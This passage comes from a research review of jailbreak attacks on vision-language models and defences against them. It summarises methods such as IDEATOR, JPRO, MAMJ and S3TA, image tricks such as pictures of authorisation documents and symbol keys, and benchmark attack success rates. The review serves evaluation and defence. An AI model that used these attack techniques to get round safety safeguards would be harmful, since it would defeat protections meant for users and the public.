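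Ma and Jiang also worked on the defensive side. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSuffix*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, protect a VLM without access to its weights. Their method has three parts:

- A diffusion model adds noise to the incoming image and removes it again, which tends to destroy adversarial changes to the pixels.
- A language model rewrites the text without changing its meaning, often making a hidden request easier to recognise.
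- A small language model, GPT-2, adds a suffix that nudges the VLM towards a safe answer. It learned to write these suffixes by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever GPT-4o judged the VLM's answer harmless.

The main test used BAP, an attack that combines a universal adversarial image with rewritten text. BlueSuffix cut BAP's success rate from 61.0% to 4.7% on LLaVA, from 62.3% to 9.4% on MiniGPT-4, and from about 41% to below 0.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Simpler defences had already brought the rate on Gemini below 3%, so BlueSuffix made the most difference on the open models. With BlueSuffix, four attacks that use only an image or only text, including GCG and VAJM, had a success rate of zero on every model. LLaVA answered 78.0% of 500 harmless prompts properly with the defence, down slightly from 81.6% without it.

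GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, which may make the results look better than they are. BlueSuffix also relies on the VLM to refuse once the harm is plain. MiniGPT-4 often didn't, and still complied with 17% of unmodified harmful requests on a second dataset. When Zhao and colleagues ran BAP again on inputs that BlueSuffix had already cleaned, the ASR on LLaVA rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%, but this was a single, fairly limited attempt to get round the defence. They didn't test BlueSuffix against IDEATOR. Cleaning up pixels should do little against an image whose effect lies in what it depicts, so the defence would have to depend mostly on the rewritten text and the suffix.

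### Later automated attackers

Other researchers have since used IDEATOR as a baseline. In *JPRO*, Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) split the attacker's job among four agents. One plans several strategies, one writes the text and the image description, one corrects images that don't match the plan, and one scores the victim's answers for harm and relevance. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of harmful requests. IDEATOR came second to JPRO in all twelve comparisons, with success rates from 46.5% to 68.5%. JPRO averaged about 70% and IDEATOR about 57%, so the reported 13% advantage is in percentage points. The gap ranged from 6 to 28 points.

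All methods in the comparison used GPT-4.1 as the attacker. Zhou and colleagues had chosen it for JPRO partly because it seldom refused the task. So the trade-off that led the Fudan group to use MiniGPT-4 had eased by 2025, and IDEATOR's loop also worked with a far more capable attacker.

Much of JPRO's lead may come from the number of attempts it allows, which is 35 (five strategies with seven rounds each). On GPT-4o it scored 60.95% on the larger set of requests, against 51.35% for IDEATOR. But when Zhou and colleagues limited JPRO to 20 or 21 attempts, it scored between 37.9% and 43.4%. If they ran IDEATOR with its usual 21, IDEATOR was the stronger attack on this model for the same number of attempts.

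Zhou and colleagues also object that IDEATOR introduces the harmful goal only in the first round, which makes later answers less harmful. But *IDEATOR* describes repeating the goal to the attacker, and the method's success on MiniGPT-4 rose with each round, so the problem can't be that general. Keeping an attacker focused on the goal does seem to help. Without guidance from its scoring agent, JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o fell to 50.35%, about the same as IDEATOR's.

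Two 2026 papers extend the search in other directions. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao let a language model build a tree of strategies and decide which branches to develop. They report the highest success rates on 11 of 12 VLMs, with up to 87.60% on GPT-4o. *Adversarial Style Optimization* takes images from existing attacks and changes only their visual style. This raised success rates, even though VLMs understand the content equally well in any style.

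*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) places IDEATOR between fixed templates and attackers that learn. IDEATOR adapts to each request, but its instructions and weights never change. The paper's method, MAMJ, improves both. A language model first studies failed attacks and rewrites the attacker's general strategy, then reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker's weights.

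IDEATOR was again the strongest earlier method, with success rates of 61.9% on GPT-4o, 56.7% on Gemini 3 Pro and 62.9% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0. MAMJ reached 82.0%, 79.3% and 83.0% with fewer rounds per request. These rates aren't comparable with JPRO's, because a harmfulness score of 4 out of 5 counts as a success here, while Zhou and colleagues required a 5.

An ablation on GPT-4o tested the two kinds of learning separately. The attacker scored 35.4% with a generic strategy, 68.7% with the improved strategy alone and 63.2% with reinforcement learning alone. The improved strategy beat IDEATOR with the same untrained model, so IDEATOR's hand-written instructions had been limiting its performance. MAMJ had the advantage of training on the same benchmark's categories of harm, but it also transferred from GPT-4o to the other two victim models without further training.

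Defences narrowed MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR. On GPT-4o, AdaShield reduced IDEATOR's success rate from 61.9% to 48.0% and MAMJ's from 82.0% to 52.7%, cutting MAMJ's lead from 20 points to less than 5. MAMJ had trained against GPT-4o without defences, and part of what it learned was evidently specific to that setting. When Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens for harmful content, checked the answers, MAMJ kept a lead of about 13 points.

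## VLJailbreakBench: how eleven models scored and where newer models stand

The Fudan group used IDEATOR to build VLJailbreakBench, a public set of 3,654 image-text pairs, and compared eleven VLMs on it in February 2025.

### How the group built it

The group worked with experts from the humanities and social sciences to list 12 topics and 46 subcategories of harm. Besides crime, the list covers subjects such as medical pseudoscience, algorithmic bias and the suppression of free speech. Gemini wrote 20 queries for each subcategory, 920 in total, that were meant to be harmful. GPT-4o and Llama 3 then filtered out the harmless ones, which left 916.

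IDEATOR turned these queries into a base set and a harder challenge set. For the base set, MiniGPT-4 attacked LLaVA-1.5, with ten attempts per query. For the challenge set, Gemini 1.5 Pro attacked GPT-4o Mini, with nine attempts per query, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refined the attacks. The group turned off Gemini's safety settings.

The base set has one pair for each of the 916 queries, and the challenge set is meant to have three. Wang, Li and colleagues explain on the benchmark's web page, *VLJailbreakBench*, that they kept pairs that had succeeded against the model under attack where they could, and a random failed pair where none had. Some of the "jailbreaks" in the benchmark may therefore never have worked on any model. The challenge set has 2,738 pairs, ten fewer than three per query would give, and the stated total for both sets is 3,654.

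### The scores of February 2025

The table gives each model's ASR on the two sets, as reported in *IDEATOR*.

| Model | Base set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.09% | 19.65% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90B) | 7.97% | 47.95% |
| GPT-4o | 8.52% | 46.31% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.85% | 72.21% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 14.85% | 50.22% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 20.63% | 71.44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.53% | 64.94% |
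| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.07% | 68.70% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 33.77% | 55.25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 35.04% | 71.40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.38% | 66.84% |

Every model had a higher ASR on the challenge set than on the base set, and the ranking changed considerably. Gemini 2.0 Flash had by far the highest ASR on the base set but the fifth highest on the challenge set. MiniGPT-v2 went from third highest to seventh. It is an older, weaker model and may have failed to follow some of the more elaborate scenarios, which would make it look safer than it is.

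Political topics, such as election manipulation and the suppression of dissent, had the highest ASR for seven of the eleven models on each set. On the challenge set they averaged 71% across the models. Harassment, violent behaviour and malware came next at about 63%, while hate speech and pornography were lowest at 46% and 47%. The high ASR for political topics may partly result from how harm is defined. A judge could mark a factual account of how governments censor the press as harmful, even though a political scientist might need it.

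### What the scores can and can't compare

The group selected the challenge set on GPT-4o Mini, which puts that model at a disadvantage. It tied with the smaller Llama model on the base set but did 22 points worse on the challenge set, and at least some of that gap probably comes from the selection. GPT-4o may also be at a disadvantage, since it comes from the same developer. For the other models, the scores are transfer rates, and an attacker who adapted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could well have exceeded 19.65%. Claude's first place is more reliable because it also did best on the base set, which the group selected on LLaVA-1.5.

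The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had helped write the challenge set and was also one of the eleven models tested. If it was equally strict with every model, the scores might shift but the ranking would not. If it was more lenient with answers that resembled its own, the Gemini models would look safer than they are. It did mark 71.44% of its own answers on the challenge set as harmful, but some leniency is still possible, so small differences between a Gemini model and another developer's model are weak evidence of which is safer.

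A more serious problem is that the group ran no control for the 916 queries, although it did run its AdvBench requests without an attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates the risk with JBB-Behaviors, a widely used list of 100 harmful goals. Without any attack, older models complied with a considerable share of the goals, and even newer models complied with some, possibly because developers' safety policies no longer forbid those goals.

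This makes Gemini 2.0 Flash's 53.38% on VLJailbreakBench's base set hard to interpret. MiniGPT-4's attacks may have worked unusually well on it, or it might have answered half of the queries without them. Claude's scores are easier to interpret because it gave harmful answers to only 10 of the 916 base pairs. It would probably have refused nearly all of the plain queries, so most of its 19.65% is likely due to the attacks.

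The scores also count pairs rather than queries, and each query has three pairs. Claude's 538 harmful answers on the challenge set could come from between 180 and 538 queries. If an attacker could try all three pairs, the ASR per query would be between 20% and 59%. The benchmark's percentages are therefore not comparable with IDEATOR's 94% on AdvBench.

VLJailbreakBench is fixed and public, so a developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident. General safety training may also teach models to recognise its typical role-plays. A falling score over the years is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a low score when the set was new.

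### The January 2026 safety report

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested five newer VLMs on the challenge set. Ma, Jiang and Yixu Wang worked on both the report and the benchmark, so this is not an independent use of it. The other fixed attacks were 360 prompts from JailbreakV-28K, which adapts jailbreak templates written for text-only models, and 5,040 from MM-SafetyBench. For comparison, the team ran four ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts are harmful but don't try to get round a model's safeguards. The classifier Qwen3Guard judged the answers.

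The table gives the share of safe answers, so higher is better.

| Model | VLJailbreakBench (challenge set) | JailbreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench | Average under attack | Average on ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.54% | 98.33% | 94.84% | 97.24% | 92.14% |
| Qwen3-VL | 60.57% | 86.17% | 89.94% | 78.89% | 83.32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.61% | 74.32% | 90.38% | 75.44% | 82.53% |
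| Grok 4.1 Fast | 45.65% | 76.04% | 85.32% | 68.34% | 67.97% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 41.72% | 55.56% | 78.75% | 58.68% | 72.04% |

In the vision-language tests, GPT-5.2 scored five points higher under attack than on the ordinary benchmarks, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly higher. These results don't support the abstract's claim of "all models degrading substantially" under attack in both text and vision-language tests. In the body of the report, Ma and colleagues make an exception for GPT-5.2 and interpret Grok's result as a sign of shallow safeguards. But each model's two averages come from different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of an attack. Measuring that would require testing the same requests with and without the attack.

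Most of the decline comes from VLJailbreakBench. On the other two attack sets alone, Qwen3-VL averages 88.1%, above its ordinary score, and Gemini 3 Pro is almost unchanged at 82.4%. Only Doubao still does clearly worse under attack. So the group's benchmark was still difficult for four of the five models nearly a year after the original test, and much more difficult than MM-SafetyBench.

GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to about 40 of 2,738 VLJailbreakBench pairs, or about 1.5%, whereas the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 46.31%. Different judges scored the two models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, with unsafe rates of 38% and 39%, also did better than the Gemini and Qwen models of 2025, but the change of judge makes the size of that improvement uncertain.

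Ma and colleagues think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to also resist adaptive attacks, which respond to the model's answers. They didn't test any such attacks with images because generating the images takes too long and gives unstable results. Their text-only tests give reason to doubt that expectation, since GPT-5.2's safety score under attack was 54.26%. The report's project page, also by Ma and colleagues, gives 82% for the model's worst case, which conflicts with the lower figure, but both are well below 97%. According to the page, models often resisted fixed templates but were highly susceptible to attacks that built up over several turns.

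*aiXamine* (2026) found a similar difference using PAIR, the text-only attack that IDEATOR is based on. On a scale where 100 is best, GPT-5 scored 98.82 and 96.80 against two other kinds of text attack but 75 against PAIR. Gemini 3 fell from about 95 to 20. Claude 4.5 stayed at 96, so a model can resist adaptive attacks, but a high score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that it will.

### Are images still the weaker side?

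VLJailbreakBench can't separate the effect of an image from that of the text beside it, because each pair changes both. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team led from Tongji University, varied them independently. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of image, and instructions that were either typed or drawn in an image, for a total of 16,320 prompts for each of 16 models. The ASR ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 8.96% and Gemini 3 Flash at 30.50%. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its lead over Claude is less certain than the gap between those two and the rest.

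Wording had the largest effect on the attack success rate (ASR), which differed by more than 40 percentage points between the most and least effective ways of framing the same goals. Images had a smaller effect, which depended on what they showed. The ASR was 34.77% with no image, 36.96% with a blank one and 47.73% with a picture of an authorisation document. This suggests that a model may treat such a picture as evidence that the request is legitimate.

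Putting the instructions in an image, the idea behind FigStep, lowered the average ASR from 50.70% to 40.59%. Misreading explains little of the drop, since the rates were still 50.89% and 42.34% when the researchers excluded cases where the model misunderstood the input. So moving a harmful instruction from text into an image is no longer a dependable way to get past a model's safeguards, though the effect varied widely between models.

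*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* compares images and text more directly by giving each of its image attacks a text counterpart. One attack replaces the words of a request with symbols and provides the key as a picture. In the text version, nonsense words replace the symbols. With five attempts per request, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of requests in the image version and 10.7% in the text version, while Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied at about the same rate in both. Another attack, which hides harmful concepts in riddles, worked better as text on every model that received both versions. On Claude, it succeeded 39.6% of the time as text and 13.8% as images.

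Across all 23 matched comparisons in the paper, the image version had the higher ASR in 11 and the text version in 12. Particular models do show real gaps, but the paper's data don't show that models are generally more vulnerable to images. Some image attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, and these could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. GPT-5.2's ASR on the four image attacks was between 8.2% and 14.4%, which is still low but well above its 1.46% rate of unsafe answers on VLJailbreakBench. The requests and the number of attempts differ, so the newness of the attacks may explain only part of the gap.

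### Models released since mid-2026

*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with images. Its benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, shows a situation before, during or after a harmful activity and asks a question about it without naming the harmful goal. The ASR was 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 66.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 45.6% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The benchmark's low threshold for success matters when comparing these rates with GPT-5.2's lower score on VLJailbreakBench. An answer needs only 3 out of 10 for harmfulness, as long as it also fits the hidden goal and has enough detail. Since the question doesn't state that goal, a model can fail by answering what looks like an ordinary question about a picture.

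Their second experiment is more useful for judging old benchmarks because it tests several attacks on the same harmful requests. S3TA, their own method, turns a request into one or more scenes, queries the model about each one separately, and combines the answers. MML, an earlier attack, encodes parts of the request and has the model decode them. The table gives the ASR for four of the seven methods.

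| Attack | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench images | 9.7% | 23.7% | 10.8% |
| FigStep | 21.3% | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| MML | 49.0% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| S3TA | 71.0% | 54.8% | 49.6% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only with MM-SafetyBench's images would have missed most of its vulnerability to jailbreaks. The choice of attack also changes the ranking. Under MML, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks perfectly safe and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost defenceless, but under S3TA they are only five points apart and GPT-5.6 Luna does worst. VLJailbreakBench could also miss weaknesses or rank models differently than other tests would, because all of its pairs come from one attack method.

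The images matter in S3TA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its questions succeeded 87.97% of the time with the images and 6.84% without them. But removing an image also removes the information in it, so to show that the visual form itself gets past the safeguards, Wu and colleagues would have had to test written descriptions of the same scenes.

None of these image tests includes the largest models released since the summer. For Anthropic's larger models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports results for attacks that change the wording of a request. Fixed methods of disguising the text succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A single persuasive prompt, with no feedback from the model, succeeded more often, at 3.00% and 0.42% respectively. On the later Fable 5.1 it succeeded 7.63% of the time, so a model's resistance can weaken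 from one release to the next.
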